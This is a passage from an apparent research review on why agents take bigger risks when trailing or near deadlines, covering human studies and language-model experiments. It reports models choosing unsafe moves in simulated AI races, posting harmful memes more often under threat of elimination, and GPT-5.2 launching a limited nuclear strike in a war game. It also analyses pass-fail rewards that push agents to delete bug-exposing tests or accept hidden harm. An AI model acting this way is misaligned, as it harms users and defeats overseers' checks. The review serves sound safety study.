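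In *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Schwarz (2012) identified another problem, which he called sorting bias. Suppose two funds normally have a volatility of 15%, but in the first half of the year one happens to have a volatility of 18% and the other 12%. If the market rises, the riskier fund will probably be ahead by June, so ranking the funds by return also tends to rank them by risk. In the second half, both go back to 15%. The winner's volatility has fallen and the loser's has risen, so the loser appears to have gambled, although neither manager was reacting to the ranking. In a falling market, the riskier fund would probably be the loser, and its fall back to 15% would look like caution. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. After correcting for the bias, Schwarz still found that managers who were behind at mid-year increased their risk, whatever the market had done in the first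 half.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Fund performance and subsequent risk* (2015) used funds' holdings to separate managers' active changes in risk from changes in the volatility of shares the funds already owned. Performance in the first half of the year did not explain the active changes.

Chen and colleagues used daily returns for US funds from 1999 to 2022, with 58,419 yearly observations. They compared funds in the top and bottom fifths at mid-year with the funds in between. Relative to the middle group, both cut their risk, with annual volatility falling by 0.42 percentage points among the leading funds and 0.34 among the trailing funds. These changes are small, since the funds' volatility averaged 20%. Leading funds also cut risk more when they were further ahead and when less of the year remained, as the theory predicts. By December, their reduction had grown to 0.82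 points, while that of the trailing funds was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The trailers' caution contradicts Chen and colleagues' own model, in which trailers should take as much risk as possible. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers may fear being fired for bad results. Sorting bias may also contribute. Cautious funds rarely finish near the top or the bottom, so both groups may contain many funds whose risk was unusually high and then returned to normal. But this bias would not easily explain why risk fell more steeply with distance among leaders than among trailers.

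A fund with low volatility can still be gambling on its rank. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010) models managers who choose between a risky share and a safe bond, and who want their results to differ as much as possible from the industry average. When the share moves by 10%, a fund that holds it gains or loses $12 million if the fund has grown to $120 million, but only $9 million if it has shrunk to $90 million. The leading managers therefore hold the share, and the trailing managers hold the bond, which will move them up the ranking if the share falls. Since the leaders have the more volatile portfolios in this model, Basak and Makarov argue that Busse's result does not rule out a tournament.

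This makes the theory harder to test, since some version of it can explain almost any pattern of volatility. Chen and colleagues partly address the problem by also measuring risk after removing general market movements, and they get similar results. The fund evidence is stronger for managers protecting large leads than for trailing managers gambling.

### Weightlifters

Sport can give clearer evidence because the choices are often visible. Olympic weightlifters have three attempts at each of two lifts and announce the weight before each attempt. Only the best successful attempt at each lift counts, much as some AI training scores only the best of several answers. A heavier weight would add more to the lifter's total, but he is less likely to lift it.

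Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared each weightlifter's choices at different ranks within a single competition, to avoid mistaking differences between strong and weak lifters for an effect of rank. They also controlled for the weight and result of the previous attempt.

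Athletes in second to sixth place announced heavier weights than they would have in first. The increase was largest in sixth place, at 0.7 to 0.9 kg in the simpler estimates and at least 1.8 kg in those that also allowed for the influence of earlier attempts on rank. An increase of 1.8 kg is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The effect shrank below sixth place, and from about seventeenth place down, athletes chose much the same weights as leaders. The largest differences between neighbouring places were between first and second, where an athlete first has a rank to gain, and between third and fourth, where he drops out of the medals. This pattern would be expected if athletes take risks to win a prize and stop when it is out of reach.

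Athletes were also more likely to fail at a given weight when they ranked near the top, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure. Someone who saw only the failed lifts might have thought leaders were taking more risk. Inferring risk from how much results vary, as the fund studies do, could lead to a similar mistake.

In *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, Nishihata and Otani (2024) studied bench-press competitions, where most lifters are amateurs with no direct financial prize. Lifters attempted heavier weights when a rival was just above or just below them, and were less likely to succeed when trying to overtake. The response to a rival just below differs from the quiz, where the leader protects her position by playing safe. A lifter keeps his best result even if he fails a later attempt, so trying a heavier weight may be the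 only way to defend his place when someone is about to pass him.

### Olympic volleyball

In *Risk-Taking in High-Stakes Competition*, Dagaev, Ibragimova and Lodneva (2026) recorded players' choices in 8,670 volleyball rallies at the 2024 Olympics. They counted powerful jump serves, attacks down the sideline and attacks through the middle as risky, and floating serves as safe. The difference in points had no significant effect on any of these choices, for men or women. Men were about 5 percentage points more likely to use a powerful jump serve near the end of a set. Women used more floating serves when they were ahead in sets. Both men and women took some additional risks in the knockout rounds.

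The lack of a response to the score is weak evidence against the tournament theory, because a risky serve can win or lose only one point, just like a safe one. A team should therefore choose whichever serve gives it the best chance of winning the rally, whatever the score. A trailing basketball team has more room to gamble, since a long shot is worth three points instead of two. Dagaev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mochon, which found that professional teams were more likely to try three-point shots when they were behind, especially when the shot could tie the game.

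### Races between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models compete with one another as companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company chooses Safe, which moves it forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5 and pays more in that round. The race ends at an unpredictable point, and the company in front wins a prize of 100. But the winner may suffer a setback that takes away the prize and everything else it has earned. The chance of a setback rises with the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. The other companies face no such risk, so a company that finishes behind is not penalized for having chosen Unsafe.

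The comparison of ranks covers two small models in races of three to five players, with prompts that gave the company no personality.

| Model | Unsafe when leading or tied for first | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano took more risk when it was behind, as human players did in an earlier two-player version of the game. GPT-5.4-nano took almost the same risk in every position. However, the researchers did not assign the ranks at random. When every company has chosen Safe, all are tied for first, so races among careful companies add many careful "leaders" to the comparison. Unsafe choices also move a company to the front, which biases the comparison in the other direction. Pham and colleagues think this may explain why the pattern reversed when prompts described GPT-5-nano's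 company as risk-seeking. With those prompts, the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

Larger models took part only in the two-player races. In these races, Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk of a setback was low and almost never when it was high, so its position in the race had little effect on its choices.

### Ranking and the threat of elimination

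In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), language models earn points called karma by posting memes in a simulated online community. A harmful meme can earn slightly more than the best harmless one, but moderators remove it 30% of the time, and the model then loses karma. On average, the best harmful meme earns about half as much as the best harmless one, so choosing it is a bad gamble that also harms others.

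Ten models competed in a tournament in which each could see the others' karma. They chose harmful memes 37.2% of the time when they ranked above the middle and 37.8% when they ranked below it. These figures are inconsistent with the ten models' individual rates, which average 46%, when they should average between 37.2% and 37.8%. If the two figures are correct, they suggest that trailing had no effect.

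Models were also more likely to choose a harmful meme after a removal (63.3%) than after a round without one (34.5%). However, models that often post harmful memes also have more of them removed, so the rounds after a removal come disproportionately from models that would have chosen harmful memes anyway. The difference is therefore weak evidence that models chase losses. Taking the risk also did not help in the final ranking, where the three models with the fewest harmful choices took the top three places.

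The effect was clearer in a separate experiment with three models, each playing alone. Harmful choices rose from 29.6% to 38.8% when a rule removed a model from the simulation for missing a karma target. A higher target without the rule, threatening language, and an instruction to earn as much karma as possible had no clear effect. In the main single-player tests, pressure made the models take more risk from the first round, but they did not become steadily more reckless, so they were reacting more to the possibility of elimination than to falling behind.

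### Poker with fewer chips

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which a player can bet all their chips at any time. Most of the study measures how aggressively the models play in general, which doesn't show how they respond to trailing. When models played against copies of themselves, the most cautious model voluntarily joined about 18% of hands, while GPT-5.4 joined about 45%.

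One experiment comes closer to testing the effect of being behind. The researchers gave a single model 500 or 100 chips instead of the usual 1,000 and left the other players' chips unchanged. Most models joined fewer hands when they had fewer chips. GPT-5.4 still joined many, but with 100 chips it raised less often before the shared cards appeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed its play.

Because the researchers chose who started with fewer chips, reckless play could not have caused the disadvantage. But the prompt did not offer a prize for finishing first or set a chip target, so a model with few chips had no particular reason to gamble on catching up. Having fewer chips also changes which bets are possible and which hands are worth playing. The results are evidence against a general tendency to become desperate when resources run low, but they do not show what these models would do if only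 first place counted.

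## Deadlines and time pressure

A deadline removes later chances to recover, which can make a gamble the best remaining choice. It also leaves less time to think, which can cause mistakes unrelated to being behind.

Suppose a factory will pay a repair crew only if a machine is working by Friday night. A careful repair works half the time. A shortcut works 60% of the time but otherwise ruins the machine. Each takes a day. With three days left, the crew's best plan is to try the careful repair twice and use the shortcut only if both attempts fail. This gives it a 90% chance of being paid and a 10% chance of ruining the machine. With one day left, its best plan is to take the shortcut, which has a 40% chance of ruining the machine. The crew would make the same choice even if it had hours to think. A crew that had to choose in ten seconds might overlook the danger and take the shortcut even with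 three days left.

### Missing a goal

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, studied what people do after the time for honest effort has run out. They gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds to make words from seven letters. Some students only had to do their best. Others had a goal of nine words per round, which about one person in ten had reached in an earlier trial, and some of these students also earned $2 each time they reached it. Afterwards the students checked their own work and reported whether they had made nine words. The reports seemed anonymous, but each student had received a unique set of letters in a final round, which let the researchers match reports to workbooks.

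| Instructions | Overstated their results at least once | Overstated when one word short |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 15% (4 of 27 cases) |
| Make nine words | 22.7% | 34% (10 of 29) |
| Make nine words for $2 | 30.2% | 48% (16 of 33) |

The students had at least 25 minutes to check and report, so hurried thinking cannot explain the false claims. Carelessness probably doesn't explain them either, because students with goals overstated their results more often than they understated them. The extra effect of the $2 was small enough to be due to chance.

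Some students with goals reported some failures honestly and lied about others. They had made an average of 5 words in the rounds where they admitted failing and about 7.5 in the rounds where they lied. Money does not explain the difference, since a false claim earned the same $2 whether the student had made three words or eight. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is harder to admit. The students were not gambling, because they had little reason to think anyone would catch them. A later review, *Immoral goals* (Ordóñez and Welsh, 2015), lists greater risk-taking as one of several ways in which goals can lead to unethical behaviour.

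### Hurry and honesty

Hurry can change behaviour before anyone has missed a goal. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning, who was secretly working for the researchers. Of the students who believed they had a few minutes to spare, 63% offered some form of help, compared with 45% of those asked to go straight over and 10% of those who believed they were already late. Some students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference.

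The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and the reason for the effect is also unclear. Some students said they had not realised, as they walked past, that the man might need help, which suggests that hurry had narrowed their attention. Others seemed to have decided not to stop, and were anxious afterwards. Darley and Batson point out that somebody was waiting for these students, so they had to choose between two people who needed them. Being late gave them a stronger reason not to stop, as well as less time to think about it.

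Experiments on lying come closer to isolating the effect of time to think. In *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) had students roll a die under a cup and offered them more money for reporting higher numbers. Only the student could see the result, so the researchers looked for lying by checking whether the six numbers were reported about equally often. Honest reports would average about 3.5. In one experiment, students rolled three times and had to report the first roll. Their reports averaged 4.56 with a 20-second limit and 3.87 without one. In another, students rolled once, and their reports averaged 4.38 with an eight-second limit and 3.42 without one.

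Each experiment had only 72 usable participants. Researchers who repeated the single-roll experiment twice, with 428 and 297 people, found no increase in cheating under time pressure. In *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 764 people online, using dice rolls that the researchers could check. They found that 27% of people with a 13-second limit cheated, compared with 25% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The limit was mild, since people without one took only about 14 seconds on average. But Cheng and colleagues also cite studies in which people became more honest when they had less time or attention to spare. The evidence that hurry alone makes people dishonest is therefore weak.

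### Pilots and project schedules

Outside the laboratory, being late usually both removes options and leaves less time to think. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) studied flights arriving at Dallas/Fort Worth airport in stormy weather and found that pilots were more likely to fly through a thunderstorm when they were more than 15 minutes late. Storms also cause delays, so the late flights may have met different weather. A pilot's losses are also not limited, because she would be in the crash herself. After hours of working towards a landing, she may be underestimating the danger rather than knowingly accepting it.

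The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a well-documented case of schedule pressure. NASA aimed to launch a key part of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004. In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank during launch, and managers let later flights go ahead before engineers had fixed the problem. Foam from the same part of the tank fatally damaged Columbia in January 2003. The accident investigation board concluded that the schedule may have influenced managers' decisions. One disaster cannot show how often schedules have this effect, because nobody investigates deadlines that pass without an accident.

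### Nuclear crises played by language models

The most dramatic evidence about deadlines and AI comes from the simulated wars in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers the simulation assigned to them. Returning all forces to their original positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, a limited nuclear strike was 450 and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres was 1,000. The side that chose the higher number generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

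Payne ran 21 games. Nine were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, victory went to whoever held more territory.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, with a deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
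| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

The wins exclude games in which a model played against itself. Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. Its highest action in a typical game rose from 175, the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, to about 900, which is between threatening to destroy cities and preparing to do so. Claude's behaviour changed little, and three of its four losses under a deadline were to GPT-5.2.

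In one game, the two sides competed for mineral deposits that would all go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won. We would expect this if agents take larger risks when they have no later chances to recover. But the deadline could have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive even if it had not been losing. Under the simulation's rules, nuclear combat also destroys forces that both sides would need in later turns. That loss doesn't matter on the last turn, so a side that is ahead also has a reason to escalate.

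### What 21 games can show

If deadlines made no difference, a split as uneven as the one in GPT-5.2's wins would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents, playing Claude in three of its four open-ended games but Gemini in five of its eight games with a deadline. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in how far it escalated. It reached the level of a nuclear strike in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

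The larger problem is that the games with deadlines also had different stories. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. In one deadline scenario, each side's prompt included a warning that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever hesitated would face "total annihilation". In another, defeat meant the end of the government and possibly execution for its leaders. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He reports that GPT-5.2 backed away from escalation in earlier rounds of the nuclear-attack scenario in which no deadline was in force. This is the closest he comes to a controlled comparison, but he gives no figures for those rounds. A better test would use one story, put the model equally far behind each time and vary only the number of turns left.

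Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model used any of them in any game. The most conciliatory action they chose was returning to the original positions, which made up about 7% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may make it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules gave a model trying to win little reason to concede, with or without a deadline. A model lost territory if it conceded while its opponent chose a higher action, and saving lives did not raise its score. Several prompts also included a warning that backing down would invite further challenges.

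All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two wars resulted from simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps higher, and this happened in 18 of the 21 games. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and a series of limited nuclear strikes (725) in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war. These two cases show how an agent can cause a disaster without choosing one if it repeatedly takes actions that leave little room for error, but they do not show that GPT-5.2 was willing to destroy cities.

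The results show that a model can look restrained in one setting and act aggressively in another, so a safety test without deadlines may miss aggressive behavior. They cannot show how often this happens. All the games used the same basic rules and the same two fictional countries, and the developers have since released newer versions of all three models.

### Why a written deadline need not shorten a model's thinking

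A deadline stated in a prompt does not limit a language model's thinking the way a shortage of time limits a person's. The model's computation depends mainly on how many tokens, or small pieces of text, it reads and writes. It may write less when given a deadline, but it doesn't have to unless software cuts it off. In Payne's simulation, the deadline was a number of turns, and the models went through the same steps of reflection, prediction and choice on the last turn as on the first.

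*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studied deadlines that software enforced. Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, and the software rejected a sample if the model's answer came too late. The settings sent with each request determined whether the model could reason before answering. When the researchers applied a 2.1-second limit to recorded answers, the late answers were worth about five times as much as those that met it. The deadline did harm by discarding finished answers, including every answer with more than 400 tokens of reasoning.

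A stated deadline can change what a model does. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiate a job contract with a time limit of four to six minutes.

| What the models were told | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| The time limit, once at the start | 4% |
| The time limit, then the seconds left at every turn | 32% |
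| A limit of five to nine messages instead | 98–100% |

The models' reasoning was about as long per message with the countdown (67 tokens) as without it (65), so the countdown changed their behaviour without changing how much they reasoned. They did even better when each message included a reminder that the deadline was approaching and an instruction to act with urgency, but not the time left. They may have been following the instruction, or responding to words that often come before a last-minute deal in human writing.

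These effects varied between models. Qwen3-8B closed about 31% of deals with its reasoning mode off, whether or not it saw the countdown. With reasoning on, it closed no more than 3%. The time limit did not make it reason less, and it used up its time after a few turns by writing about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message.

If a written deadline doesn't change a model's computation, its effect must come from information in the prompt about the remaining chances, or from what the model has learned to associate with deadlines. Neither has to lead to gambling. The negotiating models became more willing to accept an offer as time ran out, because a deal was a safe way to avoid failure. GPT-5.2 had no safe way to avoid failure on the last turn of the contest for minerals, where it would lose everything unless it gained territory.

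## Pass-fail rewards and reinforcement learners that are behind

Reinforcement learning usually looks for the behaviour with the highest average reward. When success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is the probability of success, as Li and Ng point out in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (2025). A model trained this way may therefore take a gamble that worsens its average result, measured in points, money or working code, if the gamble makes it more likely to pass.

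### Two moves left

Suppose an agent has two moves left. A careful move adds 1 point. A risky move adds 3 points with probability 0.3 and subtracts 3 with probability 0.7, so it loses 1.2 points on average.

| Points needed | Best plan | Chance of passing | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two careful moves | 100% | +2 |
| 3 or 4 | One risky move and one careful move | 30% | −0.2 |
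| 5 or 6 | Two risky moves | 9% | −2.4 |
| 7 or more | None | 0% | – |

An agent that needs 2 points should play carefully, because a risky move would cut its chance of passing from 100% to 30%. If it needs 3, it can't pass by playing carefully, but one risky move gives it a 30% chance. It has the same options and no preference for risk in both cases. If each point earned the same reward, two careful moves would be best however many points it needed.

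With more moves and smaller steps, the chance of passing rises with progress along an S-shaped curve, like the war leader's chance of keeping office. The curve is typically convex when the agent is behind and concave when it is ahead. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, built such a curve into a program that plays the board game Go. If the program expects to finish d points ahead, its chance of winning is

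1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where β is larger when the final score is more certain. Take β = 0.5. A player who expects to lose by 6 points has a 4.7% chance of winning. An even gamble between losing by 2 and losing by 14 would worsen the expected score by 2 points but raise that chance to 13.5%. A player who expects to win by 6 has a 95.3% chance. An even gamble between leads of 2 and 14 would improve the expected score by 2 points but cut the chance of winning to 86.5%. A player who cares only about winning therefore accepts the bad gamble when behind and refuses the good one when ahead.

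The curve is almost flat far from the middle. Morandin and colleagues note that programs like AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go player, choose poor moves when they are nearly certain to win or lose, because good and bad moves then give almost the same chance of winning. Bad play from a hopeless position can therefore reflect indifference between moves rather than gambling.

### When the risky move can do harm

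Some risky moves also cause damage that has nothing to do with passing. Suppose careful play succeeds with probability p and earns a reward of 1. A risky action succeeds with probability q, but it also causes harm with probability h, for which the agent loses P. Careful play is worth p on average and the risky action is worth q − hP, so the agent takes the risk when

q − p > hP.

The agent will accept a chance of harm of up to (q − p)/P. Suppose the risky action succeeds 60% of the time and the penalty is 10. If careful play succeeds 55% of the time, the agent accepts up to a 0.5% chance of harm. If careful play succeeds 30% of the time, it accepts up to 3%, and if careful play never succeeds, it accepts up to 6%.

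The agent can estimate every probability correctly and still take the risk, so better forecasts would not stop it. Whether the risk is bad for the user depends on P. If the harm is as bad for the user as losing 100 completed tasks, the user would accept at most a 0.6% chance of it, even when careful play has no chance of success. The agent accepts a chance ten times as high because its penalty is a tenth of what it should be. With the right penalty, it would still take more risk when behind, but only when the user would want it to.

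The inequality also assumes that the risky action stays available and effective as careful play becomes less likely to succeed. That seems likely when an agent cannot find a bug but could still delete the test that exposes it. But if the same obstacle halves both actions' chances of success, the gap between them also halves, and the agent accepts less harm than before.

Recent language models often judge stated gambles roughly by their average payoff, as in this calculation. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and about 7.6 sure tokens, which is cautious because the gamble averages 10. GPT-5.6 was almost exactly risk-neutral, Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other leading models, and Claude Opus 5.5 often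 refused to choose. A risk-neutral model will gamble whenever the gamble has the higher average payoff. However, a model that chooses this way in stated bets may not weigh its own training reward when it works on a task.

### Agents that can run out of resources

The AI assistant that Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe, which gives an extreme answer when its user is about to leave, has no pass mark to reach. Its rewards add up from round to round, and it gambles because it can't lose more than its remaining budget. The same researchers use a coin game to show how the number of remaining rounds changes this. In each round, a silver coin pays $1 for certain, while a gold coin pays $10 or costs $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the player runs out of money, and the player never pays more than it has. A player who starts with $1 and plays as well as possible after the first round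 can expect to finish with these amounts:

| Rounds left | Silver first | Gold first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

With one round left, a player who chooses the gold coin can win $10 but lose only $1. With ten rounds left, losing also means missing the other nine rounds. Gold's advantage also depends on having little to lose, so a player with more than $8 should choose silver in the last round.

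Jarne Ornia and colleagues show more generally that an agent with a small budget tends to be too bold when little time is left and too cautious when a lot is left. For example, a cautious assistant asks harmless questions to build up the user's patience, earning 1 point a round when a moderate answer would earn 7 on average. An agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest average reward, and it needs less budget to do this as the end approaches.

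Larger penalties don't help once the floor has cut off the losses. If the extreme answer's worst outcome were a loss of 1,000 points instead of 100, an assistant with a budget of 10 would still count it as a loss of 10. The designer would instead have to add more than 8 points to the reward for asking a harmless question. This works only if some action shares no outcomes with the dangerous one, because otherwise the extra reward makes both more attractive.

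The researchers also tried the coin game informally on five models from 2024 and 2025. With three rounds left and plenty of time to think, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold. They chose silver when told to answer quickly, and so did GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length. Gemini 2.0 Flash overlooked the floor and calculated that a loss would leave it $9 in debt. With ten rounds left, all five models correctly chose silver, but a model that overlooked the floor would choose it too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten-round calculation counted the full $10 loss in the last round instead of only the money it had. These replies suggest that a model may need good reasoning to recognize that a gamble is worthwhile, but they are too few to show how often models would gamble.

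### A trained driver running out of time

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues trained agents from scratch on a task with a deadline and a pass-fail reward. A simulated driver is stuck in a queue of cars, nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place 50% of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the attempt. The driver gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit in time and nothing otherwise, so a crash is no worse than arriving late.

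Suppose the driver is one place from the exit, and a failed overtaking attempt leaves it where it was unless it crashes. Like the repair crew with three days left, it should save the risky move for last. With two moves left, it has a 90% chance of arriving if it stays in the queue first, compared with 88% if it overtakes immediately. With one move left, it has an 80% chance if it overtakes and a 50% chance if it stays. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to adjust its overtaking to the time and distance left. Agents that could not see the time learned fixed habits that varied with the random numbers used to start their training.

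This is unusually clean evidence that being behind changes a trained agent's risk-taking, because the two actions and their odds never change. But the problem is very small, with ten positions and two actions, and the researchers did not test a reward that penalised crashes. They also found that an agent can learn to ignore bad consequences that come after the deadline. A simulated one-legged robot, rewarded for moving forward for a limited time, learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall.

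### What current training has in common with these examples

Software agents are often trained with a pass-fail reward and a limit on the length of each attempt. In the language-model training described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), an agent has up to 200 turns and 256,000 tokens to fix a software problem, and automatic tests determine its reward. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that this kind of reward puts all failed attempts in one class. An agent that fails one test earns the same as one that deletes half the program. In the harm inequality, P is zero for any damage that the tests do not detect. Incomplete tests may also accept a faulty repair, which raises the chance that a shortcut succeeds.

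*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that a pass-fail reward encourages an agent to submit a repair "at any cost", even when it is unlikely to work. A right-or-wrong exam encourages guessing in the same way, because a wrong answer scores no lower than admitting ignorance. But submitting a doubtful repair is a gamble in this report's sense only if a bad repair leaves someone worse off than no repair.

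Limits on time, steps or tokens can also make an agent fail after it has done the work. *SWE-Master* (2026) gave a reward of zero to attempts that hit such a limit, and training eventually collapsed. About 24% of these attempts had solved the problem but not submitted a solution. *SWE-Master* then adjusted the reward according to why each attempt had stopped. An agent trained under such limits has a reason to finish quickly, which may or may not involve taking risks.

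In other ways, current training differs from the coin game. Good results in the coin game add to the budget, but an agent's remaining tokens run down whether it is doing well or badly, much like the time left before a deadline. Each attempt usually starts afresh, so losses do not carry over from one task to the next. Many developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, although some recent work drops this penalty. When careful and reckless methods both always pass, they earn the same pass-fail reward, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the penalty then favours methods closer to the original model's.

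Hopeless tasks can also have no effect on training. A common method called GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. If every attempt earns zero, the rewards don't differ and the model does not change. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers earned anything under a pass-fail reward. Some answers that earned nothing had met 92% of the weighted marking criteria. A model does not learn to gamble from hopeless tasks unless a gamble sometimes succeeds during training.

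### When a larger penalty barely helps

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, found that raising P, the remedy the harm inequality suggests, can fail to stop an agent from taking the risk because of how GRPO uses the rewards. They trained three small open models on ordinary business tasks, with a hidden hazard in about 12% of attempts on average. The model could check for a hazard before acting, but each check slightly reduced its reward. The table shows how often the models caused harm when a hazard was present.

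| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After GRPO with penalties 8 times larger | After TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 100% | 94% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 85% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 79% | 99% | 96% | 57% |

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, acting directly six times and checking first twice. A successful direct attempt receives 1 and a successful checked one receives 0.9. If all eight succeed, the adjusted scores are +0.58 for acting directly and −1.73 for checking, so training strongly discourages checks. If one direct attempt causes harm and receives −10, its adjusted score is −2.65, while the checked attempts score +0.36. Changing the −10 to −80 leaves the harmful attempt at −2.65 and raises the checked ones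 only to +0.38, so enlarging a penalty can have little effect on what the model learns.

TAP, the method that Dong and colleagues propose, gives much more weight to the worst attempts in each group. It reduced harm in all three models, though all three still caused harm in most hazardous cases. On a second set of tasks, where checking meant asking for permission, TAP reduced Qwen3-8B's violations from 31% to zero, while GRPO raised them to 86%. On the business tasks, models trained with TAP completed almost as many of the safe cases as models trained with GRPO, so they were not avoiding harm by refusing to work.

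These models could nearly always have finished the task after a check, so they were not behind. The experiment shows that training for average reward can teach a model to accept rare harm in exchange for a small saving. It does not show whether the model would accept more harm as its careful options ran out. It also does not show that the models estimated the odds, because a model that never checks may only have learned a habit.

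### Graded rewards

Developers often replace pass-fail rewards with partial credit, mostly to help models learn faster. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, reports that under a pass-fail reward the model learned nothing from 70% of the training steps in the guide's hardest run, and recommends partial credit to fix this. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training system for voice agents, adds 0.1 for each successful use of a tool and subtracts 0.1 for each failed one.

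Partial credit can also remove the reason to gamble. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes two ways to score a program, by the share of tests it passes or by whether it passes all of them. Suppose an agent is almost out of time and its program passes nine of ten tests. A drastic rewrite has a 20% chance of passing all ten and an 80% chance of passing two. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the rewrite has an expected reward of 0.2, while leaving the program alone earns nothing. The agent does better to leave the program alone under the graded reward, because that earns 0.9 and the rewrite's expected reward is 0.36.

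This works because a failed rewrite loses credit that the agent already has. If a failed gamble leaves the credit untouched and does its damage elsewhere, the motive gets weaker but remains. With partial credit g for a failed attempt of either kind, the harm inequality becomes

(q − p)(1 − g) > hP.

In the earlier example, where careful play had no chance and the risky action succeeded 60% of the time, partial credit of 0.8 would cut the acceptable chance of harm from 6% to 1.2%. Smaller amounts of credit would reduce it much less. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives a failed program −10 plus 0.1 for each stage it completes, so a program that fails at the last stage earns little more than one that fails at the first.

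The Go program KataGo's reward is only partly pass-fail. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a smaller amount that depends on the score and levels off for very large margins. In one of the paper's settings, losing by 5 points is worth about −1.08 and losing by 50 about −1.38. A program facing a certain 5-point loss would then risk a 50-point loss only if it had at least a 12% chance of winning by 5. With a pure win-or-lose reward, any chance of winning would be enough.

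Rewarding points can also encourage risk. When Morandin and colleagues gave the score more weight in their program's choice of moves, the program won by larger margins but lost more often to equally strong opponents. They had expected this partly because the program would choose riskier moves that could gain more points over solid ones. They made the change during play, after the program had been trained, so the result does not show what training on the score would have produced.

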